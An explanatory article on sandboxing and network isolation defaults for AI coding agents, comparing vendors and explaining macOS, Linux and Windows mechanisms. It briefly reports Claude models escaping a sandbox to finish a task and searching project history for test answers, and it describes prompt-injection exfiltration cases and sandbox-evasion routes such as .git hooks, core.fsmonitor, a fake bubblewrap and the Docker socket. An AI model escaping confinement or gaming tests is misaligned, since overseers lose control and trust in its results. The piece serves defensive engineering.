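# Sandboxed execution and network isolation as defaults for AI agents

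## What are sandboxing and network isolation, and why does the default matter?

Sandboxing means running a program under limits, enforced from outside the program, on which files it may read or change, which other programs it may affect, and whether it may use the network. Network isolation is the part of sandboxing that blocks connections to other machines or restricts them to approved destinations. Both practices are decades older than language models, but they now matter for AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to run commands or edit files. A coding agent like OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands on a real computer, often the same one that holds its user's passwords and an employer's source code. Since 2025, the makers of such agents have increasingly restricted what those commands can do, in some products by default.

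### From a line of text to a running program

A language model only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to act on that text for it to change anything. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through the harness that OpenAI built for Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model this request along with a list of tools, one of which runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The model answers with a structured request to print the file by running `cat README.md` in a particular folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

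The same loop that prints a README can also run a harmful command. An operating system normally gives a program the rights of whoever started it, so a harness without limits can delete the user's home folder or print a private key. OpenAI's *Local shell* guide warns developers who write their own harness to always sandbox execution or put strict lists of allowed and forbidden commands in front of the shell.

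A running program is a process, and most useful commands start other processes, called child processes. For example, `npm test` launches a JavaScript project's tests, and the project's files determine what else starts. Restricting only the first process would therefore offer little protection. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that in Codex, the tools a command launches, such as git or a test runner, inherit its restrictions.

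The workspace is the folder where the user has asked the agent to work and where it may normally write. For Codex, this is the current directory plus temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Outbound access is a process's ability to open connections to other machines. Installing a software package and uploading a stolen file both require it.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of how such a theft could happen. A user asks Codex to fix a bug that someone has reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The report contains a one-line script and a request to run it and post the output. The script sends the record of the project's latest change to an outside server. Planting instructions in material that a model reads, so that it follows them as if they came from its user, is called prompt injection. Sending private data to a destination its owner did not approve is called exfiltration.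 Zed, the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a variant in which the user types only "review this PR", referring to a volunteer's proposed code change. The change includes an altered `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, with a new instruction to upload a secret key.

### One boundary for three sources of harm

Attackers are not the only worry. In May 2026, in *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic distinguished three sources of harm:

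- User misuse, where the person giving instructions means harm or is careless. Anthropic's examples include asking the agent to get round an annoying check and running a destructive command without understanding it.
- Model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.
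- External attackers, who work through prompt injection or through conventional attacks on the software around the model.

According to Anthropic, better models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Different causes need different remedies. Training may improve a model's conduct, but it does not make a user careful. A boundary around the environment limits the effects instead. Suppose a command tries to upload the file that holds a user's cloud-service key. The user may have pasted in an instruction without reading it, the model may have treated the key as the quickest way to get a program running, or the model may have followed an instruction planted in a bug report. If the key is outside the sandbox, the attempt fails in each case. Anthropic makes the same point, that if credentials never enter the sandbox,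 nothing inside can exfiltrate them, whatever the cause.

A sandbox still leaves files inside the workspace open to damage, because the agent has to be able to change them. It can protect against deliberate misuse by a user only if that user cannot turn it off.

Limits on files and limits on the network also depend on each other, as Anthropic argued in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code. Without the network limit, a command can read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and send them elsewhere. If the network is limited but files are not, a command can still edit a file that an unconfined program will later run, such as a shell's startup script, and that program then connects to the network.

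Network isolation often does more than file restrictions to protect secrets. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write only to the workspace and a few other places, but by default they can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. *Run Modes*, the permissions guide for the code editor Cursor, describes a similar default for reading. Because commands can read secrets under these defaults, the secrets stay private only if the commands cannot send them anywhere.

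### Judging an action or limiting its reach

The older safeguard is the approval prompt, which requires the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code could initially read freely but needed permission to write a file, run a command or use the network. This method relies on the user understanding the command and still paying attention. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many prompts.

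Even an attentive person, however, is judging the text of a command. Someone who approves `npm test` has approved whatever the project's test files contain, probably without opening them. Anthropic explains that Claude Code decides whether to allow a command before it runs, based on its wording, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox's restrictions therefore apply even if a command does more than its name suggests.

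Automatic rules that match the wording of commands have the same weakness. Zed lets users forbid any command that begins with `git`, but explains why this doesn't protect the `.git` folder, which holds a project's history and some scripts that run automatically. An agent can pass the git command to a second shell, save it in a script under another name, or write to the folder from Python. Users can't list every such trick, but a sandbox that blocks writes to `.git` stops them all, because each one ends in an attempt to write to that folder.

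A sandbox applies fixed limits regardless of an action's purpose, so it will permit a foolish deletion inside the workspace and refuse a sensible download from an unapproved site. Products therefore tend to combine sandboxing with approval prompts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate Codex setting for each. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A user can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox, in which case Codex does what it can within the limits. To the user, this looks the same as full-access mode, in which the agent also stops asking but runs commands with all the user's rights and no sandbox.

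### The older security principles

The underlying problem dates from the time when many people shared one large computer. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a borrowed program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass it on. Wrong results are evidence that a program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no evidence, so the customer has to prevent it.

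Lampson then listed ways a program could leak information. It could write to a file that the program's owner collects later, send a message to another process, or hide information in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program could read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information.

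The safest rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". He instead proposed transitivity, which means that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. Agent sandboxes apply that rule when child processes inherit a command's limits. Lampson also accepted that some programs that work unconfined will fail under confinement. His problem does not exactly match that of agents, because he suspected the program's owner, whereas the attacker in a prompt injection is whoever wrote the text that the model happened to read. His goal was also more ambitious. He wanted to block or at least bound every channel, while Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary.

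*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which bear directly on agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. An agent correcting a README, for example, doesn't need to write to the rest of the disk. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when the program isn't malicious.

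Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system starts with no access, and its rules state what to permit. The argument for this principle is based on what happens when someone makes a mistake. If an administrator forgets to add a website to an allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations, a download fails and somebody complains. A site missing from a list of forbidden sites stays reachable, and the omission may go unnoticed in normal use. Claude Code follows this principle for network destinations, where the list of allowed domains starts empty. It departs from the principle when the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing. By default, it then runs commands unsandboxed, unless someone has changed a setting to make it exit instead.

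Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough for people to routinely apply it correctly. This can conflict with least privilege, because tighter limits interrupt more work, and an irritated user may remove them. Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, with any violation a reason to re-examine the design.

### Four meanings of "default"

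A default is the setting that applies when nobody has changed anything. Announcements about agents use the word more loosely, and it can refer to at least four arrangements.

In the strictest sense of "default," the protection is on without the user doing anything. Codex's default permissions mode uses a sandbox that blocks network access and allows writing only in the workspace. Zed turned its sandbox on for all users with release 1.14.

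Other products offer protection as a choice during setup, so whether it is on depends on what the user picks. A third-party guide, *Google Antigravity*, describes how the setup wizard for Google's agent-based editor asks the user to choose a policy for the agent. The options include "Secure mode", but the recommended option relies on reviewing the agent's work instead. Cursor is a borderline case because its "recommended default", Auto-review, sandboxes shell commands when it can, but users can also choose a Run Everything mode with no sandbox.

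A sandbox can also be available but turned off. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user types `/sandbox` or edits a settings file. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* lists the local sandbox mode for developers' agents as disabled.

Finally, an administrator can fix the setting through a managed policy, which individual users cannot override. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows the configuration that OpenAI applies to its own staff, which permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes, so staff cannot choose full-access mode. Claude Code has comparable controls that let an organisation require the sandbox, stop the program from starting without it and forbid retries outside it. The same software may therefore run without a sandbox on a freelancer's laptop but in a mandatory one at a bank.

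A default matters more when more people leave it unchanged, but evidence on how many do is limited. UIE's *Do users change their settings* (2011) reports informal experiments by a usability research firm, which consistently found that users rarely change settings. Programmers and designers were exceptions. They had often changed more than 40% of the options in a program, and some had changed as many as 80%. A Mozilla engineer's blog post, *Writing for the 98%* (2013), argues that people do change settings when a wrong one could embarrass them, and cites a Pew survey in which 71% of respondents under 30 said they had changed their social network settings.

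Neither source studied agents, and both suggest caution in assuming that users will keep the default settings. People who use coding agents largely like to adjust things, and they may make a sandbox stricter or looser. The case for a protective default looks stronger for agents aimed at everyone else. Anthropic reasons this way about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. It argues that a typical user cannot be expected to judge a shell command, so the boundary should be absolute and always on.

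## Which products limit their agents by default, and how did that come about?

By late 2026, most well-known coding agents could run commands in a sandbox, but many of those that ran on the user's own computer left it off by default. Agents hosted on a vendor's servers generally had tighter default limits, often with little or no network access.

### Hosted agents in 2025

Codex cloud, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on OpenAI's servers, began without internet access. On 3 June 2025, OpenAI let users turn it on. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the setting was "off by default" and advised people to read about the risks before using it. *Codex agent internet access*, by the software developer Willison (2025), explains that users could list the domains the agent was allowed to reach and restrict it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information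 rather than submit it. Willison thought the approach sensible, but noted that a ready-made list called "Common dependencies" contained 71 domains, any of which might offer a way to send data out.

An agent with no network access can't download the software packages that a project needs. According to OpenAI, Codex cloud solves this by working in two phases. A setup phase runs first and can use the network to install packages. The agent then works offline, unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. The setup phase can also use secrets such as passwords, which OpenAI removes before the agent starts.

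GitHub limits internet access for its hosted agent by default but doesn't cut it off. The agent works on a task and submits the result as a proposed code change. GitHub (2025) explained on 15 July that the agent, then in public preview, had limited access to help protect users' data. A new settings page let users add sites to the allowlist, drop GitHub's recommended list, or turn the firewall off. The agent is now called Copilot cloud agent, and the firewall and recommended list are still on by default. The list covers the main sources of software packages, so the agent can install new packages in the middle of a task, which an offline Codex agent can't. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed change that shows the blocked address and the command responsible.

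Anthropic launched a hosted version of Claude Code, called Claude Code on the web, in October 2025. According to the technology news site InfoQ (2025), the service copies the user's project to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and sets internet access based on the user's settings.

### The move to users' own computers

Codex also runs on the user's own computer, through a command-line program (Codex CLI), a desktop app or an extension for code editors. By 5 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals*, the command-line program ran in a sandbox by default and needed approval to edit files outside the workspace or use the network. Codex now checks at launch whether the folder is under version control, where a tool such as git records earlier versions. If so, it recommends the mode that can write to the workspace. Otherwise it recommends read-only mode, presumably because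 a bad edit would be harder to undo.

In the same month, Anthropic added an optional sandbox to the local version of Claude Code on macOS and Linux. It also published the underlying software so other developers could sandbox their own agents.

Cursor brought sandboxing to macOS with version 2.0 of its editor. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command could read the file system, except for files the user had told Cursor to ignore. It could write only to the workspace and `/tmp`, and had no network access. The first release was available to people on individual paid plans, but not yet to companies. For models that didn't support the sandbox, Cursor fell back on its older list of commands that could run without approval.

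By February 2026, Cursor had extended the sandbox to Linux and Windows. Version 2.5 gave users finer control over network access, including a built-in list of permitted domains. According to a reply in *Cursor 2.5*, a discussion on the company's forum, an administrator's own allowlist replaces the built-in one. A company that lists only its internal website would therefore block Cursor's default domains.

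Microsoft, which owns GitHub and the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), introduced local sandboxing for Copilot in stages. On 4 February, GitHub (2026) announced an experimental VS Code feature that sandboxed terminal commands on macOS and Linux only. On 6 March, GitHub (2026) described the next release, which let users type `/yolo` to approve all of the agent's actions automatically, and suggested using this with the sandbox.

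On 2 June, GitHub (2026) released two more kinds of sandbox in public preview. One restricts the commands that Copilot runs on the user's computer, and covers macOS, Linux and Windows. The other is a temporary Linux environment on GitHub's servers. Administrators could enforce the local sandbox through the software they already used to manage staff computers. On 8 September, GitHub (2026) announced a preview of centrally managed policies for Copilot in JetBrains code editors. Copilot locks the controls that an administrator has set.

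Sandbox support on Windows has often lagged behind macOS and Linux. Many products offer it only through Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. Codex can use its Linux sandbox this way, but by June 2026 it also had a sandbox for Windows itself.

By August 2026, Zed had turned its sandbox on for all users instead of leaving it optional. An agent that needs more access can ask for it, and the user sees which privileges it is requesting and why. The agent can never request write access to the `.git` folder, because scripts placed there could later run outside the sandbox. Zed applies the sandbox to two tools, the terminal and the tool that fetches web pages.

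Google has kept sandboxing optional. In Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, users can turn the sandbox on with a command flag, an environment variable or a settings file. In Antigravity, its agent-based editor, sandboxing for terminal commands arrived first on macOS. The blogger DeepakNess noted in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that users had to turn it on. A user complained in *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that a fresh installation defaults to full access. Both are individual users' accounts, but they are consistent with Google Cloud's guide for administrators, which lists the local sandbox as disabled.

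Some smaller products have made similar choices. Kilo Code, a coding agent available as a VS Code extension, has a sandbox that blocks network access, but it is off by default, according to Kilo's *Sandboxing*. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, also leaves its sandbox off by default. Its developers describe the sandbox as an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage when a model "does something dumb".

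### The defaults in late 2026

The main coding agents started with the settings below. If an agent's sandbox is off at first use, the network column shows the setting that applies once the user turns the sandbox on. Until then, no sandbox limits its commands' network access.

| Product | Where commands run | Sandbox at first use | Network default | Platforms not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | OpenAI's containers | On | Off once the agent starts work | Not applicable |
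| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's servers | On | Recommended allowlist | Not applicable |
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's virtual machines | On | Depends on the user's settings | Not applicable |
| Codex CLI, app and editor extension | User's computer | On | Off | The original version of WSL |
| Zed | User's computer | On | Off | Windows without WSL |
| Cursor | User's computer | On in the recommended mode | Built-in list of domains | None of the three main systems |
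| Claude Code | User's computer | Off | Allowlist that starts empty | Windows without WSL2 |
| Copilot CLI and Copilot app | User's computer | Off | Open | Windows versions without recent updates |
| VS Code with Copilot | User's computer | Off | Open | None, but Windows support is experimental |
| Gemini CLI | User's computer | Off | Open in the default macOS profile | None, if the user installs container software |
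| Antigravity | User's computer | Off | Limited | Linux and Windows at introduction |
| Kilo Code | User's computer | Off | Off | Windows |

Agents that work on the user's computer now normally have a sandbox, but most don't start in one. Of the nine entries for these agents, only Codex, Zed and Cursor do, and Cursor only in its recommended mode.

In its May 2026 account of its products, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default. This default applies only when the sandbox is running, and in December 2026 Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* still described the sandbox as off by default.

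On Windows without WSL2, Claude Code can't sandbox commands and runs them unsandboxed. By contrast, Kilo Code and the Copilot app won't run the affected tool if the user has turned on the sandbox and the computer can't enforce it.

Even when turned on, GitHub's local sandbox leaves the network open. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the Copilot app's default policy allows common development tasks such as installing packages, pushing a branch and creating a pull request. The app also allows connections to the local network by default, for example to a test website running on the same computer, but the command-line version of Copilot doesn't. Changing the settings in one version doesn't affect the other.

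According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, sandboxed commands in Copilot CLI can read the project and selected system and developer-tool locations, but not the user's whole home folder. They also receive placeholders instead of the real passwords for git and GitHub, and a proxy inserts the real ones only in requests to approved destinations. These limits make an open network less dangerous by preventing some of the thefts that a closed network would block.

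However, the readable developer-tool locations include package manager settings and any access tokens stored in them. An attacker who planted instructions in a project could try to make the agent send out those tokens or the project's source code. Claude Code's sandbox does the opposite, allowing commands to read nearly everything but blocking network access.

According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the tool's default macOS sandbox limits writes to the project folder but allows broad file reads and network access. A command therefore couldn't delete the user's photographs if they were stored outside that folder, but it could still upload them. Google offers stricter profiles that limit reading or send network traffic through a proxy, but the user has to choose one.

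VS Code users can't assume that turning on the sandbox closes the network. In August 2026, Microsoft's *AI settings reference* listed three values for the sandbox: `off` disabled it, `on` isolated both files and network, and `allowNetwork` isolated only files. By December, Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warned that turning on sandboxing does not block outbound network access by default. The two descriptions may apply to different harnesses, because Microsoft was replacing VS Code's older harness with Copilot's at the time.

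Defaults also differ between products from the same company. In September 2026, OpenAI's hosted agent environments allowed outbound network access by default, while Codex cloud did not. Anthropic leaves Claude Code's local sandbox off by default, but its chat service, claude.ai, always runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine.

The default can also depend on the program an agent runs in. VS Code can host Codex and Claude as alternatives to Copilot, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists separate permission settings for each. By default, Codex still needs approval there before using the internet. If an organisation manages Copilot's settings, VS Code disables the Codex and Claude options, so users can't switch agents to avoid the rules.

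### The reasons vendors gave

Vendors of hosted agents mainly stressed the risk of data theft. When OpenAI gave Codex cloud optional internet access in June 2025, it warned in its documentation of prompt injection and the exfiltration of code or secrets. It also warned that the agent could bring in malware, vulnerable code, or content with licence restrictions. GitHub gives a similar reason for its firewall, saying that unexpected behaviour by Copilot or malicious instructions could leak sensitive information.

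For agents on users' own computers, the burden of approval prompts was a bigger factor. Anthropic says approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and describes the sandbox as a first step against careless approvals. In the documentation released with the sandbox, Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with security: constant interruptions slow down development and limit how much an agent can do on its own.

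Cursor's users could already list commands that the agent could run without asking, but the company observed that broad entries gave the agent more power than intended. Allowing `zsh`, for instance, gives the agent a shell that can run any other command. Cursor also mentioned `find`, which can delete files as well as search for them. The company chose a sandbox over more detailed lists, and the sandbox would also reduce interruptions.

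By 2026, GitHub was presenting sandboxes as a way to let agents work longer without supervision. In March, it described VS Code's agents as practical for longer and more complex tasks, and offered automatic approval and the sandbox together. In June, it argued that an assistant that runs tools, executes commands and changes files needs stronger isolation guarantees than one that only suggests text in an editor.

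Microsoft also warns that, even without an attacker or a leak, an agent with network access might change a company's cloud infrastructure, publish code or trigger a payment, and that the user may find these actions hard to reverse. Blocking the network reduces this risk for sandboxed commands, but Microsoft's own default allows outbound access until the user restricts it.

These are the vendors' own accounts, mostly from promotional or explanatory pages, so they may overstate the role of security. The products' design supports the claim that vendors wanted fewer interruptions. According to VS Code's August settings reference, turning on the sandbox also makes commands run without approval. Claude Code offers this as an option. In these modes the sandbox partly replaces human review, so the user no longer sees a command before it changes the workspace.

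None of these vendors presented its move to sandboxing as a response to a named incident. Zed comes closest, writing that the attack through an altered `AGENTS.md` file "has already happened", but it doesn't name the case.

Anthropic has written more openly than most companies about its security failures, but those failures don't explain why it introduced Claude Code's sandbox. It received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, a period that includes the sandbox's launch. Three of them let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Anthropic fixed these without using the sandbox, by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before reading the project's settings. In a February 2026 exercise, four months after the sandbox launched, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a prompt that made Claude Code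 send out cloud credentials.

Anthropic strengthened an existing boundary in Claude Cowork as a direct result of one incident. An outsider reported that Cowork could leak files through Anthropic's own web address, which was on the list of approved destinations, so Anthropic added a proxy that rejects requests made with an attacker's key.

Public accidents involving other companies' agents may also have influenced vendors, but the only evidence is timing. Approval fatigue and the wish for longer unattended runs would be enough to explain the change.

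## How does an operating-system sandbox confine a command on the user's own machine?

An operating-system sandbox attaches extra rules to a process when the process starts. A program can open files and network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Normally the kernel checks only whether the user's account has permission for the operation. For a sandboxed process, it also applies the rules that the harness supplied, and the process can't remove them.

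### One test command from start to finish

Suppose a user, Ana, asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The code is in `~/shop`, in her home folder. The agent edits a file and then requests `npm test` to check the fix. One test saves a report in `~/shop/coverage`. Another adds a line to a log in `~/shop-logs`, which is outside the workspace.

The harness first builds a policy from Ana's settings. With typical defaults, the command may read most of the disk and write in `~/shop` and a temporary folder, but it may not open network connections. The harness then translates this policy into a form the operating system can enforce: a text profile on macOS, instructions for arranging the file system on Linux, or permission entries on Windows.

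The harness then has the operating system start `npm` under the policy, so the limits apply from the program's first instruction. The harness stays outside the sandbox because it needs network access to contact the model, and the policy denies commands that access.

Next, `npm` starts Node.js, which starts a test runner, which may start another process for each test file. All of them inherit the limits.

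The coverage report saves normally. When the other test tries to open its log for writing, the kernel blocks it and returns an error such as "Operation not permitted", the same kind of error the test would get for any file that Ana's account couldn't change. The test fails, `npm` stops with an error code, and the harness passes the output to the model.

The model may find a way to finish within the limits, for instance by sending the log to the temporary folder. Otherwise, the harness can ask Ana to allow more. Cursor's *Terminal* guide lists three choices after a sandboxed command fails: skip it, run it without the sandbox, or add it to a list of commands that always run without the sandbox. Running the command without the sandbox would also give every test in the project access to the network, although Ana only needed to save a log. Zed's agent can instead request write access to only `~/shop-logs`,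 which Ana can grant for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 needed permission to go beyond it, which can come from the user or from a second AI agent that reviews the request. The proportions depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

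When the sandbox blocks an operation, it doesn't undo what the command has already done. `npm test` writes the coverage report to disk before its write to the log fails, and running it again outside the sandbox repeats every step. That is harmless for most tests, but a script that added orders to a local database before failing would add them twice.

### What the usual policy allows

Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Zed all let commands read widely but write in only a few places. Even a simple test needs to read Node.js, system libraries, stored packages and personal settings, whose locations vary between computers, so a policy that listed every file a command might read would often be wrong. Writes are easier to predict, because most programming tasks change only the project and some temporary files.

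The drawback is that commands can read Ana's credential files by default. In Claude Code, they also inherit the harness's environment variables (named values that programs pass to the programs they start), which often include access keys. OpenAI lets users make particular files, or all files matching a pattern, unreadable to Codex's commands, and Anthropic offers a similar setting for Claude Code. But few people are likely to list every secret on their computer, so most still depend on the network block. Products can allow access to chosen destinations through a proxy, a program that checks each request.

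Many programs share temporary folders, so a sandboxed command could leave a file there for an unsandboxed program to pick up. On Linux, Zed prevents this by giving each command a fresh `/tmp` and clearing it afterwards.

### Why some folders in the workspace stay read-only

Some files in a project control what other programs do, including programs outside the sandbox. The main example is the `.git` folder, which holds hooks (scripts that git runs automatically) and a settings file. One setting, `core.fsmonitor`, can name a program that git runs to find out which files have changed.

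If a sandboxed command could edit that setting, it could make git run a script that the command supplied. The script would then run with all of Ana's rights the next time she typed `git status` in an ordinary terminal. Zed warns that some terminals run git every time they display a prompt, so she might not need to type anything.

Protecting `.git` can mean protecting both a file and a folder. In a linked worktree, which is an extra working copy of a project, `.git` is a small text file that gives the location of the real folder. The sandbox needs to protect both, because a command could rewrite an unprotected text file to point to a fake folder, and might be able to change the real folder if only the file were protected. A guide to Codex on the documentation site Mintlify lists both as always read-only.

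An agent's own settings need the same protection. Codex keeps the project's `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only, and Cursor does the same for `.cursor`, whatever else the user has allowed. The `.cursor` folder can contain a file that sets the sandbox's network and file rules, so a command that could edit that file could loosen the limits on later commands.

These protections also block some legitimate work. For example, a commit writes to `.git`, so a Zed user like Ana would have to make the commit herself or let the agent run the command without a sandbox.

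### Seatbelt on macOS

The macOS sandbox is called Seatbelt, and agents can use it without installing anything. Cursor notes that Chrome and Apple's own applications also use it.

The harness writes a profile, a set of rules in a small special-purpose language, and gives it to `sandbox-exec` along with the command. Each rule allows or denies a kind of operation, often for particular paths. Ana's profile would allow reading anywhere and writing under `~/shop`, but deny network connections and writing under `~/shop/.git`. `sandbox-exec` applies the profile to itself and then replaces itself with `npm`. The harness can write a different profile for every command, so changing the policy is quick.

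Rules about files and the network aren't enough on a Mac, because programs can also act by sending requests to background services. One of these, `launchd`, starts other programs. Those programs aren't child processes of `npm`, so they wouldn't inherit its sandbox profile.

Zed lets sandboxed commands contact only the services that programming tools need. It excludes `launchd` and LaunchServices, which can start programs outside the sandbox. It also excludes the services that read the clipboard or record sound.

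### Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Linux has no single feature like Seatbelt, so agents' makers combine several.

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that programs normally share. Processes in a mount namespace have their own arrangement of the file system, and those in a network namespace have their own network connections. Setting these up normally requires administrator rights, but a user namespace lets an ordinary user do it.

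Bubblewrap is a small open-source program that creates the namespaces and starts a command inside them. Zed gives users a one-line test of whether it works: `bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo "working"`. This makes the whole disk appear read-only and then prints "working".

For Ana's tests, the harness would start from the same read-only disk. It would then place a writable `~/shop` on top, and a read-only `~/shop/.git` on top of that. The write to `~/shop-logs` would fail with the message "Read-only file system". The harness would also give the command a new network namespace with no connection to the outside, so any attempt to reach the internet would fail, however the program was written.

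Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, which Ubuntu has restricted since version 23.10 through a security system called AppArmor because attackers have misused them. On some Ubuntu versions, bubblewrap can't create a sandbox until the user makes an exception. Zed tells users how to make one for bubblewrap alone. In June 2026, OpenAI instead gave a command that switches off the restriction for the whole computer, including for programs unrelated to Codex.

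The harness must also start the real bubblewrap. In June, Codex used the first copy it found on the PATH, the list of folders a computer searches for programs. If the agent could write to one of those folders, it could put a fake copy there, and the harness would run the fake outside any sandbox. Windows Forum's *Codex CLI 0.162.0 Hardens Linux Sandbox and Fixes Windows PowerShell Issues* (2026) reports that an October release stopped writable copies of bubblewrap from weakening the sandbox in this way.

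Some older copies of bubblewrap run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. Zed does not use these copies, because the model's requests partly determine the instructions that bubblewrap receives.

Landlock controls file access without rearranging the file system. A process restricts itself by giving the kernel a list of folders and what it may do in each. The kernel then denies it any other access of the kinds the list covers. Its child processes inherit these limits, and neither they nor the original process can lift them later. This doesn't require administrator rights. With Landlock, Ana's log would fail with "Permission denied".

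Cursor uses Landlock with a user namespace, and falls back on bubblewrap. It requires Linux kernel 6.2 or later, the first version in which Landlock could stop a process from truncating a file (cutting it short or emptying it). On an older kernel, a command without permission to write to a file might still be able to erase its contents.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A filter can check which call a program is making and the call's numeric arguments, but not the text of a file name. It therefore works well for blocking all internet connections, but it can't distinguish Ana's coverage report from her log.

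Codex originally used Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). By June 2026 OpenAI was telling Linux users to install bubblewrap. One likely advantage of bubblewrap is that it makes it easier to protect folders like `.git`. Landlock's rules only grant access, so a rule that makes the workspace writable also covers everything inside it, and leaving out one subfolder means listing all the others separately. Bubblewrap can place a read-only copy of that subfolder over the original.

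Blocking the internet also leaves Unix-domain sockets open, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Docker, a popular program for running containers, accepts instructions through one of these sockets. A sandboxed command that could reach it might use Docker to start a container with access to Ana's whole disk. Zed blocks these sockets as well.

When a Linux computer can't support the sandbox, Cursor asks for approval before running commands. Zed may instead run the command without a sandbox and add a warning to the output afterward.

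### The Windows features that OpenAI rejected

Windows was the hardest system for OpenAI to support. Its security features are powerful but were meant for servers with many users, and it has no direct equivalent of Seatbelt profiles or Linux namespaces (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*).

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (OpenAI, May 2026), Wiesen recalls that Codex users on Windows had two poor options in September 2025. They could approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or use full-access mode. OpenAI considered three existing Windows features before building its own sandbox.

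AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for applications, enforces real limits but suits programs whose needs are known in advance. Codex, however, might run git, Python, a package manager or anything else the model chooses. According to an older OpenAI page, Codex's experimental Windows sandbox used permissions derived from an AppContainer profile, so OpenAI may have tried a version of this approach before switching to another.

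Windows Sandbox is a temporary virtual machine with its own desktop, which disappears when the user closes it. It offers stronger protection and runs most software, but Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the tools already installed. A separate desktop would need its own setup and a way to exchange files. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on Windows Home.

Integrity labels rank files and processes by how much Windows trusts them. A low-integrity process can't change a file at medium integrity, the normal level. OpenAI could have run commands at low integrity and marked the workspace as low too, but then any other low-integrity process on the computer, even one unrelated to Codex, could have written to the workspace. Wiesen considered that harder to justify than giving one specific sandbox access.

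### Two checks for each write

OpenAI's first prototype worked without administrator rights and relied on how Windows identifies users. Windows gives every user, group and login session a security identifier, or SID. Each file or folder has an access control list, which specifies what particular SIDs may do with it. Each running process has a token, which records whose rights the process has.

Windows also allows synthetic SIDs, which belong to no real person or group. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it write access to the workspace and any other folders the user had chosen, but explicitly denied it write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.

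Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. This kind of token carries an additional list of SIDs, and Windows allows a write only if two conditions hold. The user's account must have permission to make the change, and so must at least one SID on the list. Codex's list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users. On a Windows computer, Ana's tests would get these results:

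| Where the command tries to write | May Ana's account write there? | May a SID on the list write there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shop\coverage` | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| `shop-logs` | Yes | No | Refused |
| `shop\.git` | Yes | No, Codex has denied it | Refused |
| `C:\Windows` | No | No | Refused |

The token can only take rights away, so even if Codex mistakenly gave `sandbox-write` permission to change a system folder, Ana's account still couldn't change it. Including Everyone on the list leaves a gap, though, because sandboxed commands can change any folder outside the workspace that all users can change.

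This method changes the permissions on Ana's real files. This has little effect on other programs, because only the sandbox uses the new SID. But changing permissions throughout a large project can be slow, and Codex may have to repeat this when the policy changes. On a Mac, Codex only has to write a new profile.

### From an advisory network block to a firewall

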